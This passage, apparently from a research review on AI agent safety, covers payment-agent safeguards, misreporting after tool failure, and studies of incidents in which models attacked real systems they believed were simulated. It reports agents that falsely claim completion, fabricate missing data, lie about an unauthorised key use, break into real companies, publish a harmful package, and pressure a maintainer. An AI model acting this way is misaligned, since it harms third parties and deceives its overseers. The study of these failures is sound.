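| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column contains only zeros because the tool is designed to reject every invalid signature. All four models look equally safe in that column, but two of them would pay on about half of the false claims if connected to a tool without the signature check. After each of 257 refusals, the experimenters showed the model the true record, and it chose a safe next step every time.

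A valid signature doesn't make the claim true. Under a rule that requires any two of three people to sign, an attacker who controls two of them can get a false claim approved. In a test with Llama, every false claim went through when the attacker controlled enough signers, and none did otherwise. Zhu and colleagues had selected Llama partly because it behaved as expected in a pilot, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about models in general. Similarly, a recent date shows when someone signed, but B's invoice may have been paid by hand since then.

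Signs of authority can also make models less careful. In another experiment, Claude and Nemotron chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when a false claim came with authenticated authority to act. The increase was similar for true claims, so the models became more willing to act without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Choosing between candidate actions

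A check that can only accept or reject will block the transfer to C but leave B unpaid. PROVISO, the system by Yan and colleagues, instead compares the proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way to finish the task. In the invoice case, it could choose between paying C and paying B.

Yan and colleagues distinguish trusted sources, namely the user and whoever set up the agent, from external ones such as web pages and tool results. An action is admissible if trusted sources authorise what it does and to whom, while its other details may come from either kind of source. The invoice may therefore supply the amount but not the recipient. The designers don't program this rule into PROVISO. They label each piece of text with its source and train a small network on past outcomes to estimate the value *V*(*x*, *a*) of each candidate *a* in situation *x*. PROVISO then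 commits the action

*a*\* = argmax<sub>a</sub> [ *V*(*x*, *a*) − τ<sub>a</sub> ],

where τ<sub>a</sub> is an adjustment that sets how much evidence the system needs before it overrides the agent's proposal.

The table compares PROVISO with its strongest rival on each of four tasks. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the system flags, and a perfect score is 100.

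| Task | PROVISO | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious add-ons for agents | F1 of 85.8 | F1 of 72.0 |
| Blocking unsafe tool calls | F1 of 99.1 | F1 of 92.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | Harm score of 0, with all 80 harmless tasks completed | Harm score of 2.65, with 35 of 80 completed |
| Working despite planted instructions | 85.4% of tasks completed, 0.28% of attacks successful | 83.4% completed, 3.46% successful |

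On the last task, a different rival let through slightly fewer attacks (0.20%) but completed only 81.3% of tasks. In a quarter of the cases in a separate payment test, the notes the agent read contradicted the invoice the user had authorised. PROVISO scored 88.5% on usefulness, but only 78.5% when it could not return to its sources after a first comparison. Unsafe transfers stayed below 0.4% in both conditions.

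These are good results, but Yan and colleagues trained PROVISO separately for each benchmark and didn't test attacks designed against it. Because PROVISO relies on a learned estimate, it can't guarantee that it will never choose C. And when it tests both candidates in a restored copy, the real environment may change before the chosen candidate runs. PROVISO therefore seems best suited to picking a good proposal, with an exact check of the account number afterwards.

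### What human confirmation catches

A person can notice problems that no rule covers. An accountant may know that B's goods never arrived, or may phone B to ask about the new account number. But the approval screen has to show the relevant details, such as the account number, because "Pay B €4,000?" looks the same whether the money goes to B's account or to C's.

The software also has to wait for the user's answer before acting. Rashidi's (2026) survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes two flaws that Anthropic has since fixed in its coding agent, Claude Code. One could let a project's code run, and the other could let data leave the computer, before the user had said whether they trusted the project.

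Waiting for a person also makes stale approvals more likely. If the manager takes two days to answer, the supplier record may have changed in the meantime. Fernandez shows that the theorem applies here too. When a supervisor approves an action, it runs in the current state, not the one that prompted the request, so the system has to check the state again as it acts.

Frequent approval requests probably make people less attentive. One study in Rashidi's survey examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users routinely had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and answering constant approval prompts. It is less clear how often people approve without reading. Rashidi sorts 39 papers into 17 categories, none of which covers how people respond to such prompts. A high approval rate alone would not prove carelessness, because a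 careful reader would also approve 95 of 100 requests if 95 were harmless. A better test would mix in requests known to be wrong and count how often people reject them.

Lists of forbidden commands are a poor substitute for human approval. Another study in the survey tested 1,709 published lists and found ways around 69% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass.

It helps to ask people to confirm only effects that the system can't undo. If an agent makes 40 tool calls for each invoice and handles 50 invoices a week, asking about every call would produce 2,000 prompts a week, while asking only about payments would produce 50. With fewer prompts, each could show the full account number, where it came from, and whether it has changed since the last payment. For regular suppliers, a manager could set limits in advance, as in an open mandate, and confirm only unusual payments. This approach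 depends on labelling the tools correctly, and Waghmare and Sufi's review showed how uncertain such labels can be. A few reversible actions also need confirmation, such as the edit to B's account number that could send a later payment to C.

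## Knowing and reporting whether an action was executed

Suppose the manager has approved the payment to B, every check has passed, and the agent's software sends the order to the bank. Thirty seconds later the connection times out. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the order never arrived, is still waiting in a queue, or went through and the bank's reply was lost.

### When a payment request times out

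Sending the order again gives B €4,000 in total if the first order never arrived, but €8,000 if only the reply was lost. Giving up avoids the double payment but may leave B with nothing.

Many services solve this with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that it can be repeated safely. The agent's software might use "invoice 2291, payment 1". The bank stores the key in the same step in which it accepts the order. If a second order arrives with that key, the bank returns the first result instead of paying again. The key has to identify the payment, so if the software generates a new key for each attempt, the bank may pay twice.

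Keys also expire. Zhu, Chen and colleagues warn in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) that an expired key doesn't justify a retry. Even with a valid key, the bank's reply describes what happened to the first order, not what has happened since. If B has sent the money back, the reply would still show a successful payment.

The agent can also ask the bank whether the payment was made. A yes is conclusive, but a no may not be, because the first order could still go through or the bank's records could lag behind its payments. The agent can rely on a no only if it knows that the first order can no longer take effect and that the records are up to date.

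| What the bank offers | Safe next step after the timeout |
|---|---|
| An idempotency key that is still valid | Send the same order with the same key |
| An up-to-date status query and a time limit after which old orders lapse | Wait for the limit, ask, and pay again only if the answer is no |
| A status query but no time limit | Accept a yes, but treat a no as inconclusive |
| None of these | Have a person find out, for instance by phoning B |

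A better log on the agent's side doesn't help in the last case. The software can write "about to send" before the order and "reply received" after it, but if the log contains only the first entry, the agent can't tell whether the order or the reply was lost. A database can recover from its own log after a crash because the same system keeps the log and makes the changes. Here the bank makes the change, so if it keeps no record that the agent can consult, the agent can't tell from its own files whether the order was executed.

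### Choosing the next step from the evidence

The method of Zhu and colleagues keeps a list *K* of every state of the world that fits what the agent has observed so far. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the list becomes

*K*<sub>t+1</sub> = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *K*<sub>t</sub>, obs(*s*, *a*) = *o* },

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows from *s*, and obs(*s*, *a*) is what the agent would observe on the way. The software allows an action only if it would cause no new violation, such as a duplicate payment, in *any*, state on the list. Probabilities help it choose among the allowed actions, but they can't make a forbidden one acceptable. It declares the task complete only if the goal holds in every listed state and will still hold after all pending orders have gone through.

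After the timeout, the software's list of possible states might contain three: the order was lost, B has the money, or the order is pending and will go through within ten minutes. Paying again without an idempotency key would duplicate the payment in the last two, so the software blocks it even if a lost order is 99% likely. It then checks with the bank, whose records are up to date, and finds that the payment has not gone through. The order is therefore either lost or pending. Ten minutes later the software checks again. If the payment still has not gone through, the order was lost and paying again is safe.

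One experiment compared five ways of choosing the next step in 37 simulated cases. Stopping at once completed two cases. The other four methods each completed 28, whether they followed simple rules such as "check, then wait" or searched up to six steps ahead. Compared with one set of rules, the search saved 4 of 192 units in simulated fees but took 9.5 seconds of computing instead of 0.14. All four methods used the same list and the same safety check, so these seem to matter more than searching ahead. The four methods passed six of the remaining nine cases to a person and left three unresolved. In one case the action had succeeded, but the service offered no query that could confirm it.

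Two small language models then chose the steps themselves, with the software still blocking unsafe ones. They completed 9 of 58 cases with only the evidence, and 30 of 58 when they also had the planner's suggestion for the next step. They falsely claimed completion 218 times without suggestions and 76 times with them. The planner had an unrealistic advantage, since it had complete information about how each service could behave and when. Simple rules did as well as the planner in the first test, so they might have helped the models just as much, but the experimenters didn't try this.

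### Mistakes, guesses and knowing misstatements

A false report that B has been paid can arise in three ways. The agent makes an *honest mistake* if the bank wrongly confirmed the payment. It *guesses* if it received nothing usable and assumed the usual outcome. It makes a *knowing misstatement* if it recognised that the payment had failed but reported success. The report's wording can be identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the tool returned, what the model wrote in its reasoning before the report, and how it answers a direct question.

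The tool's output is usually enough to identify an honest mistake. Distinguishing a guess from a knowing misstatement is harder, because a model can have information in its context without using it. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 reported on logs where a search had never returned its results. None of the 200 reports mentioned the missing data, even when the prompt asked the model to be honest. When the experimenters asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model identified the gap in every log. The model could therefore find the gap, but it may not have noticed it while writing the reports.

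Reasoning written just before the report is stronger evidence. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes an agent that deployed software with a colleague's personal key, asked for permission afterwards, and was refused. In its reasoning, the agent noted that the deployment had already happened and that the key was unauthorised. It then reported that the deployment could not go ahead. In 1,081 cases where agents knowingly broke a rule, 70% of reports were false when the agent had asked for permission after acting, compared with 8% when it had not. A refusal makes such a false report look plausible, because someone who sees "permission denied" in a log may assume that nothing happened unless the log also shows the order of events.

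*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) found a similar gap between what agents noticed and what they reported. Planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents showed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of them, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports, some of which wrongly denied that the code had run.

### Reports after a tool fails

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured guessing by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and making sure that the tool returned nothing usable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or withheld the value but cited an invented policy or limitation as the reason. About 10% of responses were dishonest under a neutral prompt and 14% under a prompt to base the answer on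 the tool's result. The rate was 25% in a slightly different test that used the standard prompt of CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents.

The rate depended mostly on whether the tool marked its failure as an error. The table gives the results for the prompt with the 14% average.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout, marked as an error | 0% |
| "OK", with the response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
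| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", without the field the question asked about | 14.0% |
| "OK", with outdated information | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |

The last two figures are probably less alarming than they look, because they include responses that only repeated the tool's text. An answer such as "The balance is [REDACTED]" is useless, but it would mislead few people.

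A short added instruction reduced the share of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. It told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and listed what counts as a failure. Instructions that only told the model to check the result left between 4.5% and 6.5% of responses dishonest. Sethi and colleagues think the status line works better because it gives the model something to write other than an answer. Software can also treat a missing status line as a warning sign, since the model fabricated an answer in nearly half of the responses that left it out. The instruction was less effective with CrewAI's prompt, where it lowered the rate from 28% to 6% on a subset of the questions. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the results don't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good answer.

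These results suggest that a payment tool should return an explicit error, or "outcome unknown", and never "OK" with an empty response.

However, a visible error doesn't always prevent a false claim of success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks with visibly failed tool calls and found false claims of success in 22.8% of responses. The difference from the 0% in the table is probably due to the users' requests. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and near zero when the request was neutral or only urgent. Requests to conceal the failure also produced many false claims.

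Telling the models not to claim anything unsupported lowered the overall rate to 9.3%. Requiring a report with four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) lowered it to 0.8%, and the share of useful responses rose from 75% to 99%. The experiment changed the wording and the format together, so it is unclear which helped.

### Claiming to have read every file

Agents also misreport their work when all their tools function. *Overclaiming* means reporting an action as done when the record does not show that it was. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) counts a final response as an overclaim if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, regardless of what the agent intended.

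The experimenters gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked the agents to report what their review had covered. The files were small enough to fit in each model's context. The experimenters used the tool calls to determine which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had received even one line that appeared nowhere else. Another language model then judged what the agent had claimed.

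In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it hadn't. The table shows six of the twelve models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Share of these falsely claimed as complete | Share of these with the gap undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
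| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52% | 13% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but their users knew it had gaps. Agents covered more files when they were required to delegate work to subagents, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

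Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the 67.9% is not an estimate for everyday work. The study's results can't show whether an agent lost track of what it had read or knew it had skipped files.

Reports normally leave out some actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared the reports from 5,115 agent sessions with the session logs and found that an average report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so most actions had to go unmentioned. But a user who doesn't learn that a review was incomplete may approve something that nobody has checked.

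Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful. A grader who reads only the final report can't tell whether the work was done, and may give a lower rating to a model that admits it wasn't. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and responded by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet they were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Another possibility is that the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, so they were never penalised for claiming work they hadn't done. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

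Users also complain that agents misreport what they did. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent departing from what its user expected. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent had misrepresented what it did, for example by reporting that it had updated a file when it hadn't. This was the fourth most common of 23 kinds of failure. The figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their work. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no relation between how many had experienced each kind of failure and how often it appeared on Reddit. Participants rated such misrepresentation as severe but hard to notice, so many cases may go unreported.

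### Finishing a task and declaring it finished

An agent can also complete a task without realising it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 20 models control a simulated robot in 1,000 household tasks, such as turning on a lamp. The models saw only camera images and had to end each task with a report on its outcome. The researchers measured how often the task was complete at the end, and how often it was both complete and correctly reported.

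The models Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks (40.4% and 39.9%). Doubao both completed and correctly reported 37.1% of tasks, but InternVL did so for only 17.4%, because it often reached the goal and kept moving around until it ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem, falsely reporting success in 69.9% of its tasks. In the ten models that the experimenters examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress.

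The experimenters then told the agents when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. The share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed rose by 13.9 percentage points, and the share it both completed and correctly reported rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in a share of tasks that was 23 points lower, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its share of correctly reported completions rose by only 0.9 points. Better information about individual actions therefore seems to help mainly agents that already base their reports on what they observe.

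If the agent wrongly concludes that it has paid B, B does not get its money. If the agent fails to notice that a payment succeeded, it may pay again.

### Activity logs and report forms

Fayyazi and colleagues tested whether a message sent just before an agent's final report could prevent a false report. The agents, built on four open models, had taken unauthorised actions with simulated tools. The experimenters tried a neutral request for the report, a reminder, the true log of the agent's activity, and the four-field form from *Failure-Transparent Agents*.

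Fixes aimed at the report generally had little effect, and preventing the unauthorised action worked better. For example, when the agent had asked for permission after acting, the log reduced false reports only from 80% to 71%. Since the log listed exactly what these agents had done, a lack of information can't explain most of the remaining false reports. The form's effect depended on the model.

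With one model, gpt-oss, the form raised the rate of false reports from 16% to 42%. In one of these cases, the agent had used a colleague's access token. Its ordinary report left this out, but in the form's limitations field it falsely wrote, "None of the steps encountered policy-violations or errors." With another model, Muse, the same form raised the share of candid reports from 19% to 45%.

The form may have worked better in the earlier benchmark because those models only had to report a tool's failure, whereas these agents had to report their own rule violations. Models also differ in how they report violations when there is no special form. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied after 12 of 20 rule violations, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so after none of 10.

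Asking a second language model to check the report isn't reliable either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the contents of a database. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents designed to signal explicitly when they had finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Language models acting as judges often missed these false claims because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete. Simple statistical classifiers detected false success reliably within each benchmark.

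### How a false "done" misleads later steps

A false report does more damage when the agent bases later work on it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, told agents to download a document and then use it for a second task, but gave them no way to download it. The agents, built on 11 different models, often didn't report the failure. Some wrote a file, saved it as if it were the download, and used it for the second task. A later step that checks only whether the file exists would miss the substitution. The agent has then made content it invented look like an observation, much as a sequence model can treat its own guess as something an expert knew.

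*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which an agent looks up the addresses of several hotels and one lookup fails. The agent reports that it has retrieved all the addresses, makes up the missing one, and adds that that hotel is confirmed to be right on the beach. If the user wants a beach hotel, the next step could be to book it.

The original error is hard to find afterwards. The benchmark contains 596 records of agents at work, averaging 24 steps each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at recognising which records were unsafe, but only 36 at identifying both the faulty step and the exact kind of error, even though any step within three of the right one counted as correct.

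Suppose the invoice agent records B as paid after the timeout, but the payment order never arrived. The agent then closes the invoice, plans the week around a balance of €6,000, and dismisses B's reminder as a duplicate. These decisions would be reasonable if the entry were true. Correcting the entry later doesn't undo them, so somebody also has to find every step that relied on it.

### Marking actions as executed from records

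The evidence supports having software mark an action as executed based on records or the observed state of the world, not on the model's report that it is done. The model shouldn't be able to edit this status. If no confirmation or refusal of the payment to B arrives, the software should keep the payment as committed and mark its outcome as unknown. A system that offers only "paid" and "unpaid" would force a guess, as the requests with fixed answers did in *Failure-Transparent Agents*.

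The software can then insert the status and the bank's reference number into the final report, and leave the model to write the explanation around them. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend that interfaces show evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's account.

An activity log can show that an agent ran a command, but, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* points out, it often can't confirm claims about results, such as "the bug is fixed", which someone has to test. Looking only at the final state can also mislead. In the trials with planted code, the code left a marker file when it ran, but agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the file. In one trial, the agent saved its own report under the marker's name although the code had never run. The experimenters could tell these cases apart only because they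 had an independent history of changes to the files.

The agent must also be unable to alter the records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation that found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts. For the payment to B, the best evidence is the records of B and its bank, which the agent can't edit. If the agent can't consult those records, the outcome stays unknown until a person asks B.

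## Real actions treated as simulated ones

An agent that believes its environment is simulated has no reason to check whether a payment arrived, because it thinks no money can move. It may also try actions that it would reject if it thought they were real. In several security tests in 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations, and some stated in their reasoning that those systems were simulated. Researchers use the term *simulation awareness* for a model's stated view that all or part of its environment is simulated. The term is misleading because the view can be false.

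### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such incidents in July. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth that its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

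All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could search. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because the tests measured what the models could do.

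Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the text on its assigned target and looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with nearly the same name, broke into its systems and copied user data. It did this in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it also deleted a user's account. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

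An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model then ran a series of tests to check whether its internet access was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the entire internet. It broke into a neighbouring system, which it took for another competitor's target. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

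Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database. In its reasoning, the model described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

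In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 were wrong about what they were permitted to do, because they assumed that any system they could reach was part of the exercise. Neither relied on the idea that its surroundings were simulated.

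### From an operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to act as intended. The prompt had ruled out internet access, and security exercises often contain realistic details, so such details weren't clear evidence that a target was real. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic took as a cautiously hopeful sign.

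By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named both poor operational security and two faults in the models as causes. The September assessment calls these faults *biased reasoning* (reading evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing) and *recklessness* (continuing a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also wrote that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what the models had said.

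To find out what had driven the behaviour, the investigators cut the transcripts off at chosen points, edited the input, and had the model continue from there many times. They also showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% of them that way during the incident.

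This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies hadn't seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access, and a fair reader of the transcript would have taken that into account. Nobody asked Mythos 5 the question during the incident either, although it described 72% of the results as part of the simulation on its own.

The edited transcripts are better evidence of whether a false belief caused the harmful actions. The investigators added signs that the network was real just before the point where Mythos 5 settled on publishing the package. With these signs, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without them. This suggests that the false belief was not the main cause, because weakening it did not reduce the harmful actions.

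A line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. So the model was not simply indifferent to real harm, but it stopped only when it was nearly certain that the internet was real. It should have stopped unless it was nearly certain that the internet was simulated.

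The model's own previous steps also seem to have kept it going. It stopped in 90% of replays when a message limiting it to the systems named in its task came immediately before its next turn, but in 40% when the message came three turns earlier. When questioned shortly after it chose its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems up to 88% of the time, but by the time it published the package it almost never did. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming complete certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

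The other two models responded to different things.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | None, from the point where it recognised a real company | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty, around the time its target went down | Abandoned the task in 100% |
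| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was long established | Acted on the company's systems in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted in 23%, almost always by only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A direct prohibition from the operator | Acted in 0% |

The 5.5% figure undermines the hopeful sign from July, because the research model could easily have continued. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, so further evidence of that made no difference, but evidence about permission did.

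The later reading fits these results better, though the earlier one still explains why the models were on the internet at all. But Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it relied heavily on other language models to classify the replays. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts, but Anthropic regards these as inconclusive. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings yet.

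### Learning to act in simulations

Anthropic found no single cause for this behaviour, but two parts of training may have contributed. Models learn many tasks on imitation websites and applications, where it is correct to conclude that the environment is simulated. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used that conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour. In one episode, it noted that paying with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then paid anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. A model trained this way may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure.

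Anthropic had also prepared impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that they couldn't be completed. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the released model averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning, compared with about 2.8 for a version trained with a broader set of such tasks.

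Biased reasoning also occurs in office work. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) gave agents a staffing task in which each of two employees had a confidential reason to avoid a colleague. Of the 135 agents that tried to respect that wish, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for it. Agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim in their reasoning but still concluded that the claim wasn't false.

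### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A separate incident occurred in July 2026 at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that had deliberately given models internet access for its security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer (AISI, 2026). AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

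Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether thinking of them this way explained the attack. They started with a summary from just before the model submitted the code. Such summaries replace an agent's history when its context fills up. The researchers changed misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" and "sim", to neutral ones. They then added 0 to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some trials the model resumed the task with simulated tools, and in others it answered direct questions.

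After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run ended in an attempt.

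Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The direct question may also have raised an issue that the model hadn't considered while working. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Asking an agent whether an action is safe is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take the action.

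Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Some of its reasoning was circular, such as the argument that the exercise must be solvable and other routes looked blocked, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. In 2% of answers, it cited material it had posted itself, much like the model in the two-box game that treats its own guess as evidence about the prize.

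The researchers collected 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been bad at judging evidence, some of its errors should have supported the opposite view. They conclude that the model was probably using *motivated reasoning*, favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

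### A hundred simulated scenarios

The same team measured how common the behaviour was using 100 invented security exercises. In each, the model started from a summary of failed attempts and could apparently reach the internet. Another language model produced all the tool results, so the tested model's actions had no effect outside the test. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise, and the main stated reason when it didn't.

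| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

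Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that would still apply if the attack were easy, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles that a more capable model could overcome. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because three quarters of its runs ended early when it ran out of context.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at OpenAI's model in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. GPT-6 Astra often stated in its reasoning that it should treat its effects as real even if it might be in a simulation, as in "act as if side effects real unless explicitly instructed otherwise". It didn't always refrain from attacking after such statements, and it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

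On the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing, GPT-6 Astra requested permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. The reply named no action or target, so it couldn't count as approval of one. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the task reduced complete attacks on these scenarios from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

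### Why simulated tests are hard to interpret

In the original incidents, models wrongly said that real systems were simulated, but in the replications the systems are simulated. In the 100-scenario evaluation, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. If GPT-6 Astra attacked because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, its 32% attack rate overstates how often it would attack on the real internet.

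The stated reason may also not be the real one. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified some mistakes in the simulation, but it also claimed mistakes that didn't exist. In one case it called a file's fingerprint fake, claiming it had 63 characters when it had the correct 64. A model might make errors like this because it is looking for an excuse to continue or because it is bad at counting.

The opposite distortion occurs when a model behaves well because it realises that the test is about its conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic's later models raised it far more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

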